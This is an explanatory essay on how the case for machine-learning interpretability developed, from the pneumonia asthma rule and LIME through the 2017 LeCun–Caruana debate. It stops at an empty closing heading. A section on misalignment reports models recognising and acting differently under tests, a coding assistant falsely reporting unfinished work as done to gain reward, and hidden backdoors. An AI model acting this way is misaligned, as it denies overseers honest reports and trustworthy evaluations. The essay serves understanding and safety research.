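# How the case for interpretability moved from performance and fairness to catastrophic safety

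## What it means to interpret a model

Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs. A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns to do a task from examples rather than following rules that someone wrote down. Lenders use such models to score applicants, hospitals use them to read X-rays, and chatbots like ChatGPT run on very large ones. It is much harder to follow how these models arrive at their answers than to see the answers themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reports that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output.

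*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. The definition doesn't specify which human, or how much they have to understand. Such looseness is common in the field. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers used the word for several different things.

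### Weights and activations

The developers of a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay start with records of old loans. Each record lists the applicant's income, debts and missed payments (the input variables, or "features") and whether the applicant repaid the loan. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, an algorithm runs a record through the formula, compares the prediction with what happened, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times across all the records, and the weights stay fixed once training stops.

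A neural network is a formula of this sort with many small units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on income and −1 on debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. For an applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 2, it computes 0.5 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 1. For an applicant with the same income and a debt of 4, the total is −1, which the neuron replaces with zero. The results, 1 and 0, are activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one applicant to the next.

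Language models work this way on a vast scale. Their developers first train them to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then adjust them by rewarding the outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes activations as the long lists of numbers that come between the input words and the output words.

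Nobody can tell how a large model works just by reading those lists. It has billions or trillions of weights, a single concept may be spread over many neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process, but nobody plans the mechanisms the network learns, which can be strange. For example, researchers studying a small network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, found that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves.

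### What a test score measures

Before training begins, developers usually set part of their data aside as a test set. They may do anything they like with the training set, but they judge the model on the test set, because a model with enough weights could memorise every training record and score perfectly on those records without learning anything useful about the next applicant. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) treats this routine as the one trick that machine learning depends on.

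If a model gets 900 out of 1,000 held-out cases right, its accuracy on further cases of the same kind is very probably within about two percentage points of 90%. The score is weaker evidence about other kinds of cases. Developers typically split one dataset at random into training and test sets, as Lipton notes, so any peculiarities of the dataset appear in both.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays that turned out to be picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and not anything medical. If sicker patients more often get the portable machine, the word helps to predict disease. It helps just as much on the test images as on the training images, so the test score doesn't reveal the problem. In a hospital with different equipment, the shortcut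 can stop working and accuracy can fall sharply. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution failure, meaning that the model fails on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

People can also change their behavior in response to the model. In Lipton's example of credit scoring, a borrower can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, which makes them no better able to repay. Sometimes the test measures the wrong thing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

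Often these problems call for better tests. X-rays from a second hospital might well have exposed the "portable" shortcut without anyone looking inside the network, but only if someone had thought to collect them.

### Two routes to understanding

One way to understand a model is to build it so that people can read it. Here is an invented model for deciding on loans:

- If the applicant missed three or more payments last year, refuse.
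- Otherwise, if debt payments take more than 40% of monthly income, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve.

This is an inherently interpretable model. It consists of only these three lines, so a person who reads them knows exactly why the lender refused a given applicant and how it treats applicants in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the first kind of knowledge local and the second global. A loan officer could notice that the model ignores savings and argue about whether it should.

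Such a list may look like something a manager wrote on a whiteboard, but an algorithm can learn it from data. Rudin describes one, Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, which searches for the list with the lowest value of

(fraction of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of if-then rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Say λ is 0.01. A list with two rules that gets 12% of cases wrong scores 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. A third rule that brings the errors down to 11.5% gives 0.115 + 0.03 = 0.145, which is worse, so the algorithm leaves it out. A rule has to earn its place by removing at least one percentage point of error. The limit on length matters, since a list of several hundred rules would be no easier to take in than a small neural network.

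The other route leaves the model as it is and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. This is called post-hoc explanation, and the best-known example is the saliency map, a heat map laid over a photograph. If a network labels a picture "Siberian husky", a second program measures how much the husky score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the most influential pixels red. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A saliency map could help in such a case, because a red patch over somebody's hand would be a good reason to look further.

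But a heat map only shows where the influential pixels are, not what the network does with them. Rudin prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Post-hoc explanations can take other forms, such as telling a rejected applicant that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Lipton observes that the approach is appealing because it works on models nobody can read and doesn't reduce their accuracy. But the explanation is separate from the model, so it can describe the model incorrectly.

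Mechanistic interpretability fits neither description neatly. Like a heat map, it starts with a finished network that nobody designed to be readable, but it aims to show the actual workings, as the loan rule does. Researchers try to reverse-engineer the network into features and the computations that link them. A "feature" here is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, and no longer a column in a table. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard: a person understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They say the field is still far from most of its aims.

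### Testing behaviour and looking inside

In behavioural testing, a tester supplies inputs and judges the model by its outputs, including any chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer). White-box methods read or change the model's internal numbers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies outside examiners by the access the developer gives them. Examiners with black-box access can only send queries and study the replies. White-box access also gives them the weights, the activations and the gradients (how the output would change if a given internal number changed), and lets them train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between.

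A model can be a "black box" for two unrelated reasons. Its owner may keep it secret, or it may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Publishing the formula solves only the first problem. A company that trained a language model can look up every weight in it and still not understand how it works.

Behavioural testing has solid advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it gives concrete evidence about how a particular system behaves, and that auditors can run the same procedure on many systems regardless of their internal workings. Auditors can also send a model the same job application a thousand times with one detail changed, which would be impractical with a human recruiter.

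The main weakness of behavioral testing is that it can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts that are twenty pieces long, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues note that this makes it easy to miss a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

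White-box methods vary a good deal in how much they help researchers understand a model. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true. It may find a pattern that correlates with the property but doesn't affect what the model does. A steering vector is a direction in the activations that researchers add or subtract to see how behaviour changes, which tests cause and effect more directly. Researchers can also use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, and this can work very well without showing why the model failed.

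### Misalignment and deception

In their safety report, Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms. Lack of skill is a different problem, as when a model tries to book the right flight and fails.

Misalignment can arise because developers rewarded a poor stand-in for what they wanted, as when a chatbot trained on customer ratings learns to flatter customers. It can also arise when the reward was fine, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, if a program learns a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn identical rewards. Nobody can tell which aim the program has learned until the coin appears somewhere else.

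The same report defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal, so a false statement alone is not enough. A chatbot that invents a court case because the name sounds plausible has made an error, which researchers call a hallucination. A coding assistant comes much closer to deception if it reports success on unfinished work because reports of success earned rewards in training. Researchers can apply either definition without settling whether the model is conscious.

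Deception matters for testing because a model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that some leading models now do this. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that the results of its tests on Claude 4.6 could not serve as reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested. Some developers have begun to supplement such tests with mechanistic interpretability, but according to the Singapore Consensus, it is unclear how much the new techniques add to simpler methods.

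### Three purposes

Doshi-Velez and Kim say explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have minor consequences or where long use has already shown that a system works, as with machines that sort post by postal code. They say the need for explanation comes from what they call incompleteness, which they distinguish from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but a lender who wants "fair" decisions may be unable to write down everything that fairness requires, in which case no score can fully measure it.

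People have given interpretability three main purposes, and each rests on a different view of what outputs leave out.

The first aim is to find a model's faults and earn justified trust in it. The argument is that a record of correct answers doesn't show why the model got them right, so it doesn't show whether the model will keep answering correctly in new conditions.

Another purpose of interpreting a model is to protect people subject to automated decisions. On this view, people need the reasons for a decision to contest it, and others need them to check it for discrimination, but the decision alone doesn't include those reasons.

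The most recent reason for interpreting models is to detect dangerous aims. On this view, good behaviour, even across many tests, does not show what a model is pursuing or what it would do if it had the chance to act otherwise.

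## 2015–2017: accurate models that were right for the wrong reasons

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Home treatment was cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer than a hospital stay. The researchers' findings later became a standard argument for interpretability.

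### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals in 23 American states. Each record held 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients, then used each one to predict which of the other 4,352 were most likely to survive. Among the roughly 30% that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

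Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described the rest of the project. Rich Caruana, by then at Microsoft Research, had worked on the original project. Neural networks were its most accurate models and strong candidates for a clinical trial. But another method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

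The rule reflected a real pattern in the records, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. None of the 46 variables recorded the treatment, so the rule learner linked the lower death rate to asthma instead.

The team assumed that the neural networks, too, had learned that asthma lowered risk. It could have fixed that, for instance by removing the asthma variable and retraining. But the researchers worried that they had no way to tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also got prompt treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a single weight. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered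 risk, but anyone could find that weight and change it.

The documentary evidence for this story is somewhat limited. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner but prints only two sample rules, neither about asthma. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care. The pattern is well supported, though, because they found it again when they trained a new model on the same patients.

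The usual measure of the accuracy the team gave up is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. According to Caruana and colleagues, the networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, and scored 0.86 to its 0.77 on a second set. The larger gap is probably misleading. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper et al., 2005) reports that logistic regression scored 0.83 on the second set with 1,200 training patients and fell to 0.77 with 1,601, possibly because of how it selected variables. Five of the ten other models tested did about as well as the best network, with no statistically significant difference.

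### Why the test score looked fine

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die without intensive care, 6% die with it, and 11% of other pneumonia patients die. Hospitals give all the asthmatics intensive care, so an accurate model trained on the hospitals' records will predict a 6% risk for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. The patients in the test set got the same care at the same hospitals, so 6% of the asthmatics among them died too, and the model scores very well.

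Suppose a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. If 1,000 asthmatics come in next year, all of them will be sent home, and 200 will die instead of 60. Correcting the model beforehand to predict 20% for asthmatics would have made its test results worse.

The model predicts who will die under the care that hospitals already give, but doctors want to know who would die at home. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues more generally that a model can predict outcomes accurately under one treatment policy and still harm patients when doctors use it to change that policy.

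The Pittsburgh researchers knew about the gap. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model trained only on inpatients assumes that the low-risk ones would do equally well at home. In the second set of records, the best network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients. Cooper et al. acknowledge that 132 of them had been in hospital and that nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The assumption isn't always disastrous. The same paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which clinicians who could see a model's mortality predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming anyone's well-being.

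A better test might have caught the "portable" shortcut in the X-ray network. In the pneumonia study, such a test would have meant sending asthmatics home to see how many died, so that study is a stronger argument for interpretability.

### A model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as the ones the project had rejected, but one that doctors could read and correct. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has this form:

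g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which risks can be added. β₀ is the baseline. Each fᵢ is a curve showing how much one variable adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map showing the same for two variables together. Basic logistic regression has only the first sum and requires each fᵢ to be a straight line, while this model allows it to bend.

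The training algorithm fits the single-variable curves first, then searches for pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Together with the 46 single-variable curves, that makes 56 graphs, few enough for a doctor to look through.

The graph for age stands at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about +0.35 for those over 85. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If nothing else about an 86-year-old raises or lowers the risk, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, a risk of about 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which brings the risk to about 30%.

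The graph for asthma has only two values, "no" and "yes", and the model puts "yes" below zero. A doctor who knows why can delete the term or redraw it above zero. In the invented example, with the other patients as the baseline, the model would learn an asthma term of about −0.66, but the correct value for patients at home is about +0.70. Deleting the term gives asthmatics a predicted risk of 11%, which is still much too low but is above the 8% cut-off, so they would stay in hospital.

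Caruana and colleagues compared the model with several others on the pneumonia records and on a much larger set from a modern hospital, where the task was to predict which patients would need readmission within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
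| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model matched or beat random forests and LogitBoost on both tasks. Those two methods are hard to read because they combine many decision trees. The comparison didn't include neural networks, but if the earlier ones really did score 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the pneumonia records, they would have scored about 0.86, much the same as the additive model.

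The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected that these patients, like the asthmatics, were getting earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the database recorded a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or had not been noted. These findings support the team's decision in the 1990s, since it had feared undiscovered patterns like these.

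Reading the graphs still takes medical knowledge, and sometimes even that can't settle what a pattern means. Risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement, and the second might reflect doctors treating very old patients differently or be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal, because adding or removing a variable and retraining would change some of the other curves. The readmission model also has more than 4,000 terms, too many to go through, so they show the six that matter most for each of three patients.

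In a slide from his talk in *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients that scores an AUC of 0.95. He argued that even this model would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. He also used the pneumonia case in a conference debate that year.

### LIME: explaining a model from outside

Additive models suit tables in which every column means something. They are much less help with photographs, since a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took the post-hoc route. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), explains one prediction at a time and works on any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. For a photograph that a classifier has labelled "wolf", it works like this:

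1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. (For a text, the pieces are words.)
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run each copy through the classifier and note the probability it gives for "wolf".
4. Give the copies that most resemble the original the most weight.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts those probabilities from which patches are visible, using only a few patches.

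LIME's explanation consists of the patches that add most to the "wolf" probability. Suppose the classifier gives the original photograph a 90% chance of showing a wolf, 85% with the animal's face greyed out, and 20% with the snow greyed out. LIME will then highlight the snow.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier and x is the photograph. L measures how badly g imitates f on the altered copies:

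L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in it. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks towards zero as the copy becomes less like the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, like the penalty for each rule in Rudin's rule lists. In the version Ribeiro and colleagues tested, Ω(g) is zero up to a fixed number of patches or words and infinite beyond it.

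The formula only has to match the classifier near this one photograph, much as a straight line can match a short stretch of a curve. If the classifier's behaviour bends sharply even there, no simple formula will be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that a list of patches can't express some reasons, such as why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) checked whether LIME's explanations were true by testing them on models trained to use at most ten words to judge any product review, so the words that mattered were known. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them. That is encouraging, but researchers don't know in advance which inputs matter to a large neural network. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also showed that LIME's procedure introduces its own uncertainty.

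### Headers, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues then tried LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". The classifier got 94% of held-out messages right, but LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

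The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of these accidental clues. Its score on held-out messages was lower, 88.6%, but on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages it got 69.0% right, while the original got 57.3%. Anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the worse classifier. Most of the crowd workers who saw explanations from both picked the better one, though they had no training in machine learning.

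Testing on the fresh web pages also exposed the problem and told the researchers which classifier was better, but the explanations helped identify the cause. In a further experiment, crowd workers read the explanations and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant. The retrained classifiers did better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

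They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken one husky in snow for a wolf and one wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

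| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The large change in the second row is good evidence that the explanations helped people find this fault. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Seventeen of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier, and there was no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The students also didn't judge a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations make people distrust bad models or just models in general. The fault was also easy to see once the snow was highlighted, whereas people need to know about asthma to be alarmed by a model that associates it with lower risk.

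### What exactly were people asking for?

By 2017 researchers had many interpretability methods but no agreed way to tell whether they worked. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the usual standard amounted to "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that explanations are necessary when a problem can't be fully specified, and the difficulty of defining fairness was only one example. Engineers also can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and sometimes a model is trained to optimize a proxy for the real objective, as when a clinical system aims to control cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. The pneumonia models had this last problem, since they predicted deaths in hospital as a proxy for danger at home.

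Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether explanations help them catch more errors. Explanations written by people are an important baseline.
- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simplified task. They might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
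- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules, ideally one that earlier experiments with people have validated.

The evaluation should match the claim, so researchers who say a method helps doctors should test it with doctors. By this standard, the evidence from the period was modest. The husky experiment was human-grounded, and LIME's recovery of known words was functionally grounded. Caruana and colleagues interpreted the pneumonia graphs themselves and did not run an experiment in which doctors used them to make decisions. User studies became more common later, partly because DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded them.

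Lipton had raised a more basic objection in 2016. Researchers said they wanted interpretability for trust, clues about causes, good performance in new conditions, useful information and fair decisions, but these aims can conflict. If trust means confidence that a model predicts well, high accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But somebody might trust a crime forecast to be accurate and still not trust it to account for racial bias in the data. And a simpler model might win doctors' trust now but hold back improvements in care later if it is less accurate.

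Lipton also disputed the common belief that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are plainly more interpretable than deep neural networks. They are more interpretable in the sense that we understand their training better, because mathematicians can prove that it will settle on a single solution. But a person couldn't work through the whole calculation of a linear model with thousands of inputs, and might be able to for a small network. The parts of a linear model also often lack an intuitive meaning, because the model may need elaborate hand-made inputs to match a network's accuracy.

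A model's weights can mislead even when they seem intuitive. In Lipton's example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall ill, a model that leaves out frailty can make the vaccine look harmful.

This is a good argument against treating "linear" as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the Pittsburgh team chose wrongly. With 46 familiar variables, the researchers could find and change the asthma weight in their logistic regression, which they couldn't do in the network.

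Other researchers answered some of Lipton's points. He asked researchers to say which kind of interpretability they meant and to show that they had achieved it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim gave them a way to do both. The additive models had already weakened his point about hand-made inputs, at least for tabular medical data. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the raw measurements with ranges chosen by medical experts, the model's AUC fell by about 0.01. They agreed with Lipton's point about causes.

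*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, found that reviews of the field still confused explaining a black box with building a readable model. Lipton's warning that post-hoc explanations can mislead also remained unresolved. People often give respectable reasons for biased decisions, and he pointed to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" can disguise racial discrimination. A method designed to produce explanations that people like could similarly disguise a model's bias, and the drop in users' trust in the husky experiment doesn't rule that out.

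Critics of interpretability research objected that we let people make decisions without inspecting their brains, so we shouldn't ask more of machines. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, replied that people can often explain their actions in terms of how the world works, and that those who deny this still ask others for reasons. With the title, he mocked a claim he kept hearing from researchers, that doctors would never accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. He wrote that few of these researchers had asked doctors what they wanted.

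## 2017–2020: the argument that results are what matter

On 7 December 2017, four machine-learning researchers publicly debated whether interpretability is necessary. They met in Long Beach, California, at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main annual conferences. Rich Caruana, of the pneumonia study, and Patrice Simard, both from Microsoft, argued that it is necessary, against Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University. The official listing, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), omits Weinberger.

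The setting favoured Caruana and Simard, who were two of the five organisers of the symposium that hosted the debate. The symposium's abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (also the title of the later survey), had already argued that black-box models would not be enough to make self-driving cars safe, because engineers need ways to understand rare but serious mistakes.

LeCun's main argument came from medicine. Drug companies test a new drug in stages, first on animals and then on people, and stop a trial early if too many patients die or the drug is clearly working. The patients' results are what matter. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. LeCun said he would rather have a model that predicts well than one he could interpret.

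Caruana replied with the example of the pneumonia networks, which had scored well on held-out patients even though they had probably learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The test had the same flaw as the model, so the score couldn't expose it. The team found the flaw only because they could read another model trained on the same records. LeCun conceded only that people have to be careful about how they test.

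Caruana's networks had passed a test on old records, while LeCun was describing a clinical trial. In a trial of a pneumonia model, researchers would let the model decide who goes home in one randomly chosen group of patients, let doctors decide in another, and count the deaths in each. A large enough trial would have revealed the asthma problem, so the pneumonia study doesn't refute LeCun, but the evidence would have been the deaths of asthmatics. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) says the rule turned up one night and the doctors explained it at the next project meeting.

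Most medical AI doesn't go through trials like these, though anyone who would give up interpretability because trials are better should want it to. David Naylor, a physician who worked with the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to promote AI to doctors, said in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that most such tools are diagnostic tests or predictive indices. He thought they needed careful validation but couldn't reasonably go through the same testing as drugs. Cassan's *AI in Healthcare* reports that in 2023 the cardiologist Eric Topol was still complaining about the lack of solid evidence behind many of the algorithms that American regulators had cleared.

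### Alchemy and steam engines

LeCun had already defended results over understanding that week. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, had said in an award speech at the same conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He said alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes him as wanting "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge" behind systems that govern healthcare and influence elections.

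The next day LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, partly because theorists don't study a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training would reach a good solution.

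David Abel, a doctoral student whose notes appear in KDnuggets' *NIPS 2017 Key Points & Summary Notes* (2017), found that most people he talked to at the conference supported Rahimi's speech. Abel took it as a plea for more careful experiments rather than for theory. Rahimi's answer to LeCun partly supports that reading, since he asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would always exist.

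Rahimi's complaint that researchers didn't understand their training methods was slightly different from the issue the debaters disagreed about. A hospital with a perfect theory of why training works might still not know what its own network had learned about asthma. But LeCun's argument from history applies to both complaints, and events since then have supported it. *My NIPS write up*, by a data scientist who attended, doubted that results would get much better unless researchers concentrated on quality work instead of trying random things for small gains in accuracy. Results have improved enormously since 2017, even though researchers still often can't trace how a model gets from an input to an output.

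The steam engine is a less comforting example than LeCun made it sound. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century and killed many people. Engineers could learn from the wreckage because each explosion was obvious and destroyed only one ship or factory.

### Can people explain themselves?

In a 2018 interview with *Wired*, Hinton said it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted that AI systems explain how they work. He argued that people can't do this either. When they hire someone, they rely partly on gut feeling, and if made to explain the decision, they have to make up a story. He wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance, for example by running experiments to see whether a system is biased or kills fewer people than a human would.

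He made the same point to the University of Toronto by writing a "2" and asking what makes it a two. He said that whatever features people name, he can produce a two that has none of them. Radiologists likewise can't fully explain how they read a scan.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues, developed this into an argument that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We expect a judge to explain a sentence in terms of what the judge believed and was trying to achieve, not in terms of neurons. Zerilli and his colleagues thought we should ask for the same sort of explanation from an algorithm. They objected to demanding an account of an algorithm's inner workings when we don't demand one of people.

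LeCun was still making the comparison in December 2023. In the discussion Cassan summarises, he said that human explanations are mostly rationalisations, and that passengers trust a taxi driver's brain without being able to explain it. He said the answer was testing and clinical trials more than explainability.

The comparison leaves out some of the reasons we trust taxi drivers. We know from a century of experience that human drivers get tired, get drunk and look at their phones, and a new driver is likely to fail in much the same ways. A neural network may fail for less familiar reasons, as when one that reads X-rays is misled by the word "portable" in the corner of the image. Drivers also make their mistakes separately, but a fault in a model installed in a million cars is in all of them at once. Both points suggest that we should test a model harder than we test a person, though they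 don't show that we need to look inside it.

### The surgeon with the 90% cure rate

On 20 February 2020, Hinton made the argument on Twitter. He asked his followers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

If those two numbers are all you know, you should choose the AI. The AI researcher Kate Crawford asked in reply about the other 10%. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes her suggestion that the AI might have learned mostly from data on white men and do consistently worse for women and Black patients. In that case, the right choice depends on who "you" are.

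In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 have typical tumours and 200 have unusual ones. The AI cures 95% of the typical cases and 70% of the unusual ones, for a total of 760 + 140 = 900 patients, or 90%. The human surgeon cures 80% of both kinds. A patient with an unusual tumour should choose the human, and a hospital that sends each patient to the better surgeon will cure 760 + 160 = 920.

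*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* points out that this depends on which patients each surgeon fails. If the AI fails only the most severe cases, and the human would fail all of those too, everybody should choose the AI. "The human surgeon" also stands for many surgical teams, some of which may do better than 90%. A Chilean magazine article, *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (2021), also calls Hinton's choice a misleading dichotomy, and charts how the better option might change with the complexity of the cancer and how typical the patient is.

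This is a good objection to relying on averages but a weak one to relying on results, because the hospital could find the 70% by counting cures separately for typical and unusual tumours, without knowing how the AI works. It would have to think of dividing the patients that way, though, and it would need enough patients of each kind. Another objection is that Hinton assumed the readable alternative would be less accurate, which Rudin denies.

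### Three defences of the black box

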